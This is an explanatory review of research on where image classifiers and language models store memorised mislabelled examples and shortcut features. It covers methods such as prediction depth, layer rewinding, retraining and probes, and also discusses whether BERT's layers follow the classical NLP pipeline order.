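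The training method also affects the depth. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 images. The standard version used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as confidence in the correct answer grows, and updated the weights after small random batches. The altered version used a loss that stops driving updates once an answer is correct, and it made very small updates computed from all the images at once. With both changes, the training images formed clusters only in the last layers. Neither change alone had this effect.

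None of those images had a randomised label, so late clustering alone doesn't mean the data has been corrupted. But accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The altered network may have relied more on memorising individual images, which would make late clustering a sign of memorisation. Baldock and colleagues note that many unknown factors may have contributed.

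Late settling also has more ordinary causes. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) used prediction depth to examine a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Some images that people found easy, including some with cluttered backgrounds or text, settled only in late layers. In a few images of aeroplanes, the network seems to have mistaken the vapour trail for part of a bird.

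### Replacing and retraining layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the claim about late layers by intervening on the weights (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023). They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (handwritten digits) to a wrong class and trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer. Below, accuracy on mislabelled images means the share to which the network assigns the wrong label it was trained on.

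They began with what they call gradient accounting. For every layer, they compared the gradient from the mislabelled images, meaning the direction and size of the change those images would make to each weight in training, with the gradient from the clean ones. No layer stood out as receiving much more from the mislabelled images. Across the whole network, though, the mislabelled images, which were 10% of the total, produced about as large a gradient as all the clean images together, and it pointed in nearly the opposite direction while the network was learning the wrong labels.

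Gradients show which layers training is pushing to change, but the memory may end up in other layers. In the next test, layer rewinding, Maini and colleagues replaced one layer's weights in the trained network with its weights from an earlier stage of training, left the other layers alone, and measured accuracy again. During training, accuracy on mislabelled images had stayed below 20% until epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If the last layers held the memory, rewinding them to an earlier epoch should have erased it, but doing so had little effect.

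Some other layers did matter, but their positions varied with the architecture and dataset. Most of them also mattered for clean images, so rewinding them may just have damaged the network in general.

Stephenson and colleagues had used the same operation and obtained the opposite result. When they rewound the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and left the three linear layers after it unchanged, test accuracy returned to more than 90% of its peak before memorisation began. The two experiments differ in architecture, dataset, length of training (1,000 epochs against 50) and measure. Stephenson and colleagues looked for recovered accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues looked for lost accuracy on mislabelled ones. Nobody has isolated which difference is responsible.

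To deal with general damage, Maini and colleagues added a retraining step. They reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong labels to nearly 100% of the mislabelled images, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The information that singles out those images must have survived in the frozen layers.

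High accuracy on the mislabelled images shows that the network can do without whatever the original layer had stored about them, but low accuracy doesn't show that it needs that information. Many settings of a layer can classify the clean images correctly, and only some of them preserve the memorised labels. For one layer of the MNIST network, accuracy on mislabelled images passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. Maini and colleagues state this limit clearly, but in their appendix they describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorising mislabelled images, which goes beyond what the test can show.

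As with ablation, another part of the network may hold the same information as the part the researchers changed. The experiment is therefore evidence against the last layer alone storing this information, but it doesn't rule out several late layers storing it redundantly.

### From layers to neurons

Maini and colleagues then examined individual channels. For a given image, they searched for the channel whose removal would most damage the network's prediction for that image while sparing its predictions for others. They set that channel to zero and repeated the process until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones. The critical channels were spread across several layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

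Maini and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons, scattered through the network, holds each memorised example. But their count may partly reflect the example's margin, which is the gap between the network's two highest class scores. Baldock and colleagues found that images with a large prediction depth tend to have small margins. Predictions for mislabelled training images settle late, so many of these images probably have small margins, which are easy to overturn. Five channels may therefore be enough to change the network's answer even if they don't store it.

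Some independent evidence supports the finding that memorisation is scattered across layers. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) added noise to neurons in image classifiers and found that those critical for memorising minority examples were spread over several early layers. For image generators, however, *Finding DoRI* (2025) casts doubt on searching for such neurons at all. Very different activation patterns could lead a diffusion model to reproduce the same memorised training image, so a list of neurons active on one occasion would not cover the other patterns.

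Maini and colleagues also trained networks in which they chose in advance where memorisation should happen. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons always active. Each training image also switches on its own small subset of the remaining neurons, which are meant to memorise whatever is peculiar to that image. At test time, the researchers set all of these extra neurons to zero.

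| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | All neurons active | Memorisation neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Clean training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The 3.1% is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, presumably because the remaining neurons usually give the true class. Most of the clean images the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or themselves mislabelled in the original dataset. The method shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons in every layer. But like joint training of exits, it produces a different network, so it cannot show where an ordinary network stores memorised examples.

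### How a late answer can depend on early weights

The late switch in the votes is compatible with the redundancy of the last layers. For example, suppose a small network classifies cats and dogs, and its training set includes one cat photograph, $x^*$, labelled "dog".

The first layer computes two numbers. One is $s$, which is $1$ for images that look like a cat and $-1$ for images that look like a dog. The other is $m$, which is $1$ for $x^*$ and $0$ for every other image. The second layer computes $s' = s - 2m$. The third outputs "cat" if $s'$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

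After the first layer, $x^*$ is at $(1, 1)$, ordinary cats at $(1, 0)$ and dogs at $(-1, 0)$. $x^*$ is 1 away from the cats and about 2.2 from the dogs, so a nearest-neighbour vote gives "cat". After the second layer, $x^*$ has the value $-1$, the same as the dogs.

| Layer | Vote for $x^*$ after this layer | Likely answer for $x^*$ after retraining only this layer on clean images |
|---|---|---|
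| 1 | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | cat |
| 3 | dog | dog |

The network's answer for the mislabelled photograph $x^*$ settles at layer 2, but the weights that recognise the photograph are in layer 1. Layer 3 passes Maini and colleagues' test for redundancy, because clean images are enough to teach it that a negative value means "dog". A logistic regression fitted after layer 1 with $x^*$ among its examples could compute $s - 2m$, and the wrong label would then appear at layer 1.

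On clean images $m$ is always 0, so retraining layer 2 on them does not train it to subtract $m$, and the wrong label disappears. Yet nothing in layer 2 identifies the photograph. It only acts on a signal from an earlier layer. Stephenson and colleagues' result from rewinding a late layer could have arisen in this way, with the layer necessary for using the memory but not for storing it.

Prediction depth therefore shows where in the network the wrong label wins the vote. Retraining tests whether the rest of the network can produce that label without what one layer has learned. The toy network shows that the two methods can give different results, but layers in real image classifiers may not have such distinct roles.

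The older interpretation is still used in practice. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) looks for mislabelled data in a network's intermediate activations, on the grounds that later layers are more likely to overfit. Using intermediate activations only requires the true classes to be readable before the output, which the readings support. The paper's explanation for the overfitting is less well supported. It says that gradients shrink on their way back to the early layers, leaving the later ones to fit the noise, but Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in VGG-16 and found that they did not vanish in the early layers.

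### Wrong labels in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, first tested whether the methods for locating memorisation work. They trained 12-layer language models on a task with wrong labels and let only two layers change, so they knew where the memorisation had to be. Retraining layers, or swapping them with layers from a model trained on correct labels, almost always identified those layers. A gradient method and a probing method each picked a correct layer only a little over 60% of the time, compared with one in six for a random pick.

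The probing method involved training a readout to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones and finding the layer where its score rose most, which is close to inferring depth from an accuracy curve. It performed worse than the interventions, which is direct evidence against relying on that inference alone. However, the comparison somewhat favours the interventions, because they replace whole layers and the setup confines memorisation to particular layers.

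Dankers and Titov then trained all the layers of four models on 12 text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, with 15% of the labels wrong. Changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% as much memorisation as changing the whole model would. They also changed groups of neighbouring layers, which addresses the problem that other layers can compensate when only one is changed. In two tasks that they examined closely, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to undo the memorisation completely.

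The most important layers depended on the task. They were the early layers when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the very first layers and some middle ones when it worked on film reviews. Across tasks, deeper layers mattered more where the model generalised better to new examples. Dankers and Titov conclude that many layers together gradually shift a mislabelled example towards its assigned class.

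Late layers do matter in some cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared a language model before and after it had memorised wrong answers in a reasoning task. Patching activations from the model before memorisation into layers of the model after memorisation sharply reduced its recall of the wrong answers and restored accuracy on new examples to 100%. Recall in that task depended on the higher layers. As in the toy network, this shows that recall passes through those layers, but not where the model first identifies a memorised example.

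### Memorised text

Most recent work on memorisation in language models concerns passages that a model can repeat word for word, which differs from memorising a wrong label. Here too, reading predictions from the layers and intervening on them give different pictures. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the logit lens to several models. The probability of the correct next word rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and ordinary passages, so the late rise is mainly a feature of how these models produce output. Memorised words still had a clear advantage and became highly predictable well before the last layer. Adding noise, however, disrupted the early layers most. The study's hypothesis is that early layers set up the recall and later ones turn it into words.

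In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced memorisation through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated how much each parameter's updates had helped the model learn a given passage. These contributions were spread through the model but peaked in the lower layers. When they set a tiny share of the highest-ranked internal parameters to zero, the models could no longer repeat the passages, but their predictions on other text barely changed.

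That last test ruled out the input embeddings, the table that converts each piece of text into numbers. The estimates had ranked the embeddings highest, but zeroing them damaged the model's general language ability at the same rate as its recall. Eichin and colleagues interpreted the high ranking as a by-product of training. The estimates alone would have pointed to the wrong part of the model.

Layers may also be the wrong unit for locating memorisation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated memorisation from other abilities by sorting directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them. The approach worked in language models and vision transformers. Suppressing the directions associated with memorisation made language models repeat less training text, but it also made them worse at arithmetic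 and recalling facts.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) report a similar overlap in *Memorization Sinks*. They trained small models on repeated children's stories, some with random strings added. Removing the neurons linked to the ordinary stories damaged the model's general language ability more than removing those linked to the random strings. Nothing else in the data helps to predict a random string or a random label, so mislabelled images may be an unusually easy case for locating memories.

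Ghosal and colleagues also extended example-tied dropout to language models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each repeated document had its own set of neurons during training. Removing those neurons afterwards closed more than half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated text and its loss on new text, and the model did no worse on new text than one trained in the standard way.

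## Whether shortcut features sit in early layers

A shortcut feature gives a network a rule that works for most of the training set but fails in the cases that matter, whereas a randomised label gives it only a single image to memorise. A core feature predicts the label in those cases too. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, which is a shortcut feature, while the shape of the cow is a core feature.

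If shortcuts sat in early layers, early exits would find them with little compute. Murali and colleagues argue that harmful shortcuts appear in early layers, but a later study that retrained parts of networks found that the effects of shortcuts were spread across many layers.

### The argument from easy features

Murali and colleagues start from three premises:

1. A shortcut harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.
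2. Early layers tend to learn easy features, and later layers harder ones.
3. Networks learn easy features earlier in training than hard ones.

One paper concludes that researchers can often detect harmful shortcuts by watching the early layers during the first epochs of training. The warning sign is a peak at low prediction depth, which means that the nearest-neighbour votes for many images settle in the first few layers. Easy tasks produce this peak even without a shortcut, so it suggests a shortcut mainly when the task is known to be hard.

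How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network. Suppose every even digit in a training set has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron can learn the position of the patch, but a Deep Sets network cannot, because it processes pieces of the image separately and then combines them without regard to position. The patch is therefore harmful only to the multilayer perceptron.

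### Which half of a paired image the network uses

Murali and colleagues tested the first premise on six combinations of stacked pictures, including the digits and clothing described earlier. They called the top picture the shortcut and the bottom one the core feature. For each combination, they trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs and measured its accuracy with the top picture blanked out. The table gives averages over four runs, with the mean prediction depth of each dataset in brackets. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

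| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

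Every network scored about 99% or more with both pictures visible, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal reliance on a shortcut. In the first five rows, the network relied on whichever picture had the lower depth.

The result in the last row is less clear. The shortcut there is a white patch in the corner of one of the two classes of Japanese character, and the network should have clearly relied on it over the other feature. Murali and colleagues explain that the two features differ in depth by only about 1, so the network learned different features from different random starts. The large spread between runs fits this explanation. The test may also have contributed, because blanking out the top picture removes the patch, but a missing patch also indicates one of the classes. A network that combined both features could therefore get an intermediate score.

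The depths in the table describe each dataset on its own, not the two halves of a paired image inside the ResNet-18. The experiment therefore shows that a feature's depth in one setting helps predict whether a network will prefer it in another, but not which layers of the ResNet-18 process the digit.

### Easy features that are not earlier

A feature can also be easier to learn without appearing in an earlier layer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In their main experiments, each input is a list of 100 numbers,

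$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $z_s$ is the value of the shortcut, $z_c$ is the value of the core feature, $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature is in the input. In one setting, the sign of $z_c$ gave the right class 90% of the time and the sign of $z_s$ 85% of the time, but the shortcut was 64 times larger. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias grew as the researchers added layers.

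A linear readout of the input can recover either feature exactly, so by that measure both have an availability depth of zero, and the networks' preference for the shortcut can't be due to it becoming available first. But a nearest-neighbour vote would favour the shortcut from the start, because the shortcut is the larger feature and dominates the distances between inputs. Prediction depth may therefore be a better guide than linear probes to what a network will learn, at least for shortcuts that stand out by their size.

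### Patches, chest drains and backgrounds

Murali and colleagues next looked for early peaks in networks with a suspected shortcut. They trained a VGG16 on Kuzushiji-MNIST images with a white patch added at a different position for each of the ten classes. The network's mean prediction depth was 1.06, compared with 5.25 for a VGG16 trained without patches. On the original images, the network trained with patches scored about 8%, slightly worse than guessing, while the one trained without them scored about 98%. In this case the early peak did come with heavy reliance on the shortcut.

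The most realistic case involves pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of diagnosed patients often show one. A network that detects drains can therefore score well but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the NIH dataset and evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 for diseased patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, using the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Mean prediction depth was 53.43 on a version of the dataset in which every diseased patient had a drain and 75.33 on a version in which none did. Images with drains also contained more usable information about the label, as measured by $\mathcal{V}$-information.

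These results suggest that the network relies on drains, but patients with a drain may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse or the presence of other equipment. The NIH dataset doesn't record drains, so the researchers used a second network to find them, trained on X-rays and reports from a different dataset. Random errors in the second network's labels would tend to shrink the gap in AUC rather than create it. A more direct test would be to digitally remove the drains and measure the change in the first network's scores.

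The training history supports the third premise. After one epoch, the DenseNet already had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40, which Murali and colleagues attribute to shortcuts, barely changed after that, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images.

In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell cows from birds, using images of which 90% showed cows on grass or birds on water. It reached 97.2% accuracy on the training images but only 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. A second network, trained with balanced backgrounds, reached 80.2% on the reversed images, and its answers settled in later layers. The background evidently made early settling possible, although the comparison is between two different networks.

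### What the heat maps show

A low prediction depth shows that the answer settles early but not which feature settles it. To identify the feature, Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the image regions where changes in a layer's activations would most affect a chosen score. The maps highlighted the white patch at layer 1 of the VGG16, and drains and other irrelevant marks in the early layers of the DenseNet. For two more networks, trained to detect pneumonia and Covid-19 from X-rays, the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. For both of these tasks, the healthy and diseased images came mostly or entirely from different sources, so marks specific to a source could reveal the label.

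The maps help researchers decide what to test next, but they don't prove that a network uses the highlighted region. Murali and colleagues computed them for a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour vote at each layer, not for the network's final answer, and later layers may not use the activations behind that vote. The VGG16's 8% accuracy without patches is much stronger evidence that it uses the patches than its heat map is.

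### Erasing what an early exit can read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attached an exit to an intermediate layer and alternated between two steps during training. First, they trained the exit to predict the label, without letting this change the rest of the network. Then they froze the exit and changed the early layers below it until the exit gave every class an equal probability. This removes whatever feature the exit was using, without anyone having to name it.

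One test of the sieve used images that paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture of a car or truck. After standard training, accuracy stayed at 100% when the picture was randomised and fell to about chance when the digit was randomised. The picture was partly readable in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less so in the later ones. With the sieve, the picture became more readable in the later layers. Accuracy with a randomised picture fell to 49%, so the network no longer relied on the digit.

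The digit information that the exit could read in early layers therefore mattered for what the later layers learned. But the sieve produces a different network, and Tiwari and Shenoy chose its settings using images with randomised digits, which favoured networks that ignored the digits. Better readability also improved use of the picture only slightly, with accuracy on images with randomised digits rising from 58% without the sieve to 62% with it. Tiwari and Shenoy caution that "simple", "spurious" and "early" features don't correspond one to one.

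### Training parts of a network on different data

The most detailed test of where shortcuts do their damage is by Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- In CIFAR-10, they blended an MNIST digit into the corner of each image as a watermark that matched the class.
- In Waterbirds, which contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, they matched the background to the type of bird.
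- In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, they selected images so that gender predicted hair colour, the label.

Each shortcut had a clean training set, in which it did not predict the label, and a skewed one, in which it almost always did. The clean CIFAR-10 images still had watermarks, but random ones. Each of the four types of network was divided into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, where block 5 is the final linear layer.

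They then trained mixed networks whose early blocks learned from one dataset and whose later blocks learned from the other. To make a mixed network with clean early blocks, they trained a clean network alongside it from the same starting weights. At each step, they updated the clean network on a batch of clean images and the mixed network on skewed versions of the same images, then copied the clean network's early blocks into the mixed one. This let the later blocks adapt to the early ones gradually, as in normal training.

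Let $E_c$ and $E_s$ be the error rates of the fully clean and fully skewed networks on clean test images. Let $E_{c\to s}(i)$ be the error rate with the first $i$ blocks clean and the rest skewed, and let $E_{s\to c}(i)$ be the error rate for the reverse. Tsoy and Konstantinov define

$$\mathrm{encoding}(i)=E_s-E_{c\to s}(i),\qquad \mathrm{forgetting}(i)=E_{s\to c}(i)-E_c .$$

Encoding is the damage that disappears when the first $i$ blocks are clean and the later blocks learn from skewed data. Forgetting is the damage that remains when the first $i$ blocks are skewed and the later blocks learn from clean data. Both measures rise from 0 at $i=0$ to $E_s-E_c$ at $i=6$. A block's share is how much each measure rises when that block is added.

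For example, the watermark raised VGG-11's error from 7.2% to 52.4%. Block 3 accounts for 72.3% of the encoding. The reported shares imply an error of about 44% with blocks 0 to 2 clean, and about 11% with block 3 clean as well. The next table shows the blocks with the largest shares in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Watermark (CIFAR-10) | Background (Waterbirds) | Gender (CelebA) |
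|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | Blocks 1 and 2: 40.3% and 39.5% | Block 2: 30.3% | Block 4: 58.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Block 3: 45.6% | Block 4: 35.4% | Block 4: 64.5% |
| VGG-11 | Block 3: 72.3% | Block 3: 51.6% | Block 4: 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Block 3: 67.6% | Block 3: 62.4% | Block 4: 59.4% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this by saying that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut. That is true only in comparison with forgetting, because in ten of the twelve cases the largest share falls in one of the last two blocks before the final layer. The location also depends on training. When they trained VGG-11 from scratch, the largest share for the watermark moved from block 3 to block 4.

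No single block accounted for the whole effect. When the researchers made one block of DeiT-Ti clean at a time and trained the others on watermarked images, the reductions in damage for the six blocks added up to about 150%. The effects overlap because several blocks could each partly suppress the shortcut. In the reverse test, one block trained on watermarked images in an otherwise clean network did almost no harm, and the six effects added up to about 3%.

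Between 67% and 88% of forgetting fell in the final layer, meaning that this share of the damage disappears when only that layer is trained on clean data. For VGG-11 with the watermark, the error would fall from 52.4% to about 18%. The word "forgetting" is therefore somewhat misleading, because most of the information about the object was still available to a linear readout just before the output, but the skewed network's final layer didn't use it well.

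### How far the studies conflict

The VGG-11 results may be compatible with the claim that easy shortcuts appear early. A white patch gave VGG16 a mean prediction depth of about 1, while the encoding of a watermark in VGG-11 falls mostly in block 3. But a block's share of the encoding doesn't measure where the watermark becomes readable. If the clean early blocks still pass the watermark on, later blocks can learn to exploit it, and the early blocks get a small share.

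A further result from Tsoy and Konstantinov suggests that this happens. They tested the mixed networks on images whose watermarks always matched the class. With blocks 0 to 2 clean, the error was 0.3%, the same as for the fully skewed network, so those blocks must have preserved the watermark well. The error rose to 2.4% when block 3 was also clean, and to 7.2%, the same as for the clean network, when block 4 was as well. Since random watermarks don't help with the clean task, the clean network probably discards them in blocks 3 and 4. An early exit might read the watermark in block 1 even though whether the watermark does harm depends largely on the data used to train block 3.

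The two studies are compatible for patches and watermarks, but the CelebA results are harder to reconcile with early detection. The CelebA shortcut increased the error from about 6% to about 20%, and all four networks encoded it mostly in block 4. Nobody measured prediction depth in these networks, so an early peak is still possible. But gender is more abstract than a white patch, and networks may not represent it in an easily readable form until later layers. An early peak is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but the lack of an early peak isn't good evidence that a network has no shortcut.

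Tsoy and Konstantinov found that their measures helped predict which blocks would respond to freezing or a changed learning rate, but not which would respond to a change in weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Because the location of shortcut features varied so much, they recommend choosing which layers to modify for each dataset and architecture.

### Testing exits where the features disagree

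When the shortcut and the core feature point to the same label, an exit can be correct using either one. Test cases where the two features point to different labels show which one the exit used, as with the third input bit in the toy network.

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to Waterbirds and CelebA. They trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch and fitted a linear exit to each layer. The early exits misclassified nearly all images from the smallest conflicting group, such as birds on the "wrong" background, and were more confident in these errors than in their others. The error on the same images was much lower at the final layer.

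Tiwari and colleagues interpret the early errors as a strong indication that the network depends on the shortcut. The drop in error at the final layer supports a weaker conclusion, that the early exits depend on the shortcut but the full network's answer does not follow it for many of these images. Class imbalance may also explain some of the errors. More than three quarters of the Waterbirds training images belong to one class, so an exit that usually predicted that class would misclassify many conflicting images from the other class even if it ignored the background. Comparing birds of the same species on both backgrounds would distinguish the two explanations.

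The exits' errors are still useful in training, even if they don't reveal which features the final network uses. Only 10% to 20% of the images that the exits misclassified belonged to the conflicting group, so Tiwari and colleagues gave confident errors more weight in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 89.8%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary distillation, and the earliest exits helped most.

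To infer more about depth, researchers can compare each exit with the full network on the same conflicting cases:

| Exit's answers | Full network's answers | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | Follow the shortcut | The shortcut is readable at this layer, and the network relies on it |
| Follow the shortcut | Follow the core feature | The shortcut is readable at this layer, but it does not decide the network's answer |
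| Follow the core feature | Follow the shortcut | The core feature is readable at this layer, but the network relies on the shortcut |

Researchers should train the exits on data in which the shortcut and the core feature are independent. If the two are correlated, an exit may rely on the shortcut even where the core feature is just as easy to decode, for the same reasons that a whole network does. Researchers can also train a separate probe for each feature to see whether a layer contains both.

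Suitable test cases can be hard to find. Blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA, so estimates for that group are noisy, and researchers must already suspect that gender is the shortcut to look for them. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a way to find possible shortcuts without labelling them. The method collects images from different classes that a network assigns to the same class, then searches the activations just before the final layer for what those images share. This can suggest which conflicting cases to build, but it doesn't show how early the shared feature appears.

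Even well-chosen conflicting cases show only which feature an answer follows, not which layers of the network use it. The Waterbirds dataset would suit a test of which layers do, because the same bird can appear on either background. A researcher could run the network on a bird over water, patch in activations from the same bird over land one layer at a time, and record which patches change the answer.

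## The order of linguistic features in BERT

BERT is a 2018 language model trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. It is a transformer with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large version.

Before models like BERT, engineers often analysed sentences with a chain of separate programs. The first tagged each word's part of speech. Others then worked out the grammatical structure, found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she" (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argue that the information for these steps appears in BERT's layers in roughly the same order. Their evidence comes only from probes, which can detect where information is available but not where BERT uses it.

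### Two measures of a task's layer

Alain and Bengio gave each of their probes on image networks a single layer. Tenney and colleagues gave each probe a mixture of layers instead. They froze BERT and trained probes for eight labelling tasks, and each probe read only the one or two stretches of the sentence that needed a label. For a word with activations $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, where layer 0 is the input embeddings, the probe received

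$$\tilde h=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)} .$$

The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets them together with the scale $\gamma$ and the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s^{(\ell)} .$$

The second measure, the expected layer, needs a series of probes. The first has only layer 0, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full network. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score when layer $\ell$ joins the mixture, then

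$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{Score}^{(\ell)}-\mathrm{Score}^{(\ell-1)},\qquad E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}} .$$

The following scores, for three tasks in a four-layer network, are invented to show the calculation.

| Task | Layer 0 only | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
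| A | 60 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 1.4 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 2.7 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 2.5 |

Task A gains 20, 8, 2 and 0 points at layers 1 to 4, so its expected layer is $(1\cdot20+2\cdot8+3\cdot2+4\cdot0)/30=1.4$. Task C gains only at layers 1 and 4, so its expected layer of 2.5 falls between layers 2 and 3, which contributed nothing. If adding layer 4 lowered task A's score from 90 to 87, its expected layer would fall to 1.1, even though the gains at the first three layers would be the same.

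For BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found expected layers of about 3.4 for parts of speech, 3.8 for phrase structure, 4.6 for names, 5.7 for grammatical dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles and 9.5 for coreference. The centres of gravity were closer together, between about 11.7 and 15.8.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe that tags parts of speech correctly may be reading the tags from the activations. It may also just recognise each word and have learned that word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to tell how much a probe can achieve by the second route. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

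$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two main layers. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on tagging but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Dropout, a common method for keeping probes from memorising, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

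Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The next table gives the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained layer with random weights.

| Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, and hardly more accurate on layer 2 than on random weights. But words are harder to recognise from layer 2, so a probe there has to get more of its accuracy from other information. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's small lead may come from easier access to the words themselves. They describe layer 2's selectivity as consistently higher across probes and tasks, but in their results for grammatical dependencies, the simpler of the two probes had a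 selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

There is reason for caution about any claim that parts of speech come first in BERT, because a word's identity reveals much about its part of speech and is easiest to read near the input. This problem affects the expected layer less than raw accuracy, because the expected layer counts only gains over a probe on the input embeddings, and that probe can already memorise each word's usual tag. However, Tenney and colleagues used nonlinear probes, which Hewitt and Liang found less selective, and such probes can compute part of the answer themselves by combining features from several layers.

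Control tasks also have a weakness, because a probe's success on them depends partly on the activations. A probe can memorise a word's random tag only if it can recognise the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that this success is due to the probe alone. It tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.5% on randomly assigned tags. Judged by selectivity, this probe would be the worst of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. Barez and colleagues still include selectivity among the standard checks in 2026, but they conclude only that researchers can't tell what a probe relied on when its selectivity is low.

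### Testing the order with statistics

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object that earlier researchers judged the order by eye. Across the eight tasks, they found that the expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.32, which could easily be chance). The two measures are supposed to locate the same information, so this disagreement casts doubt on the claim that BERT follows the pipeline order.

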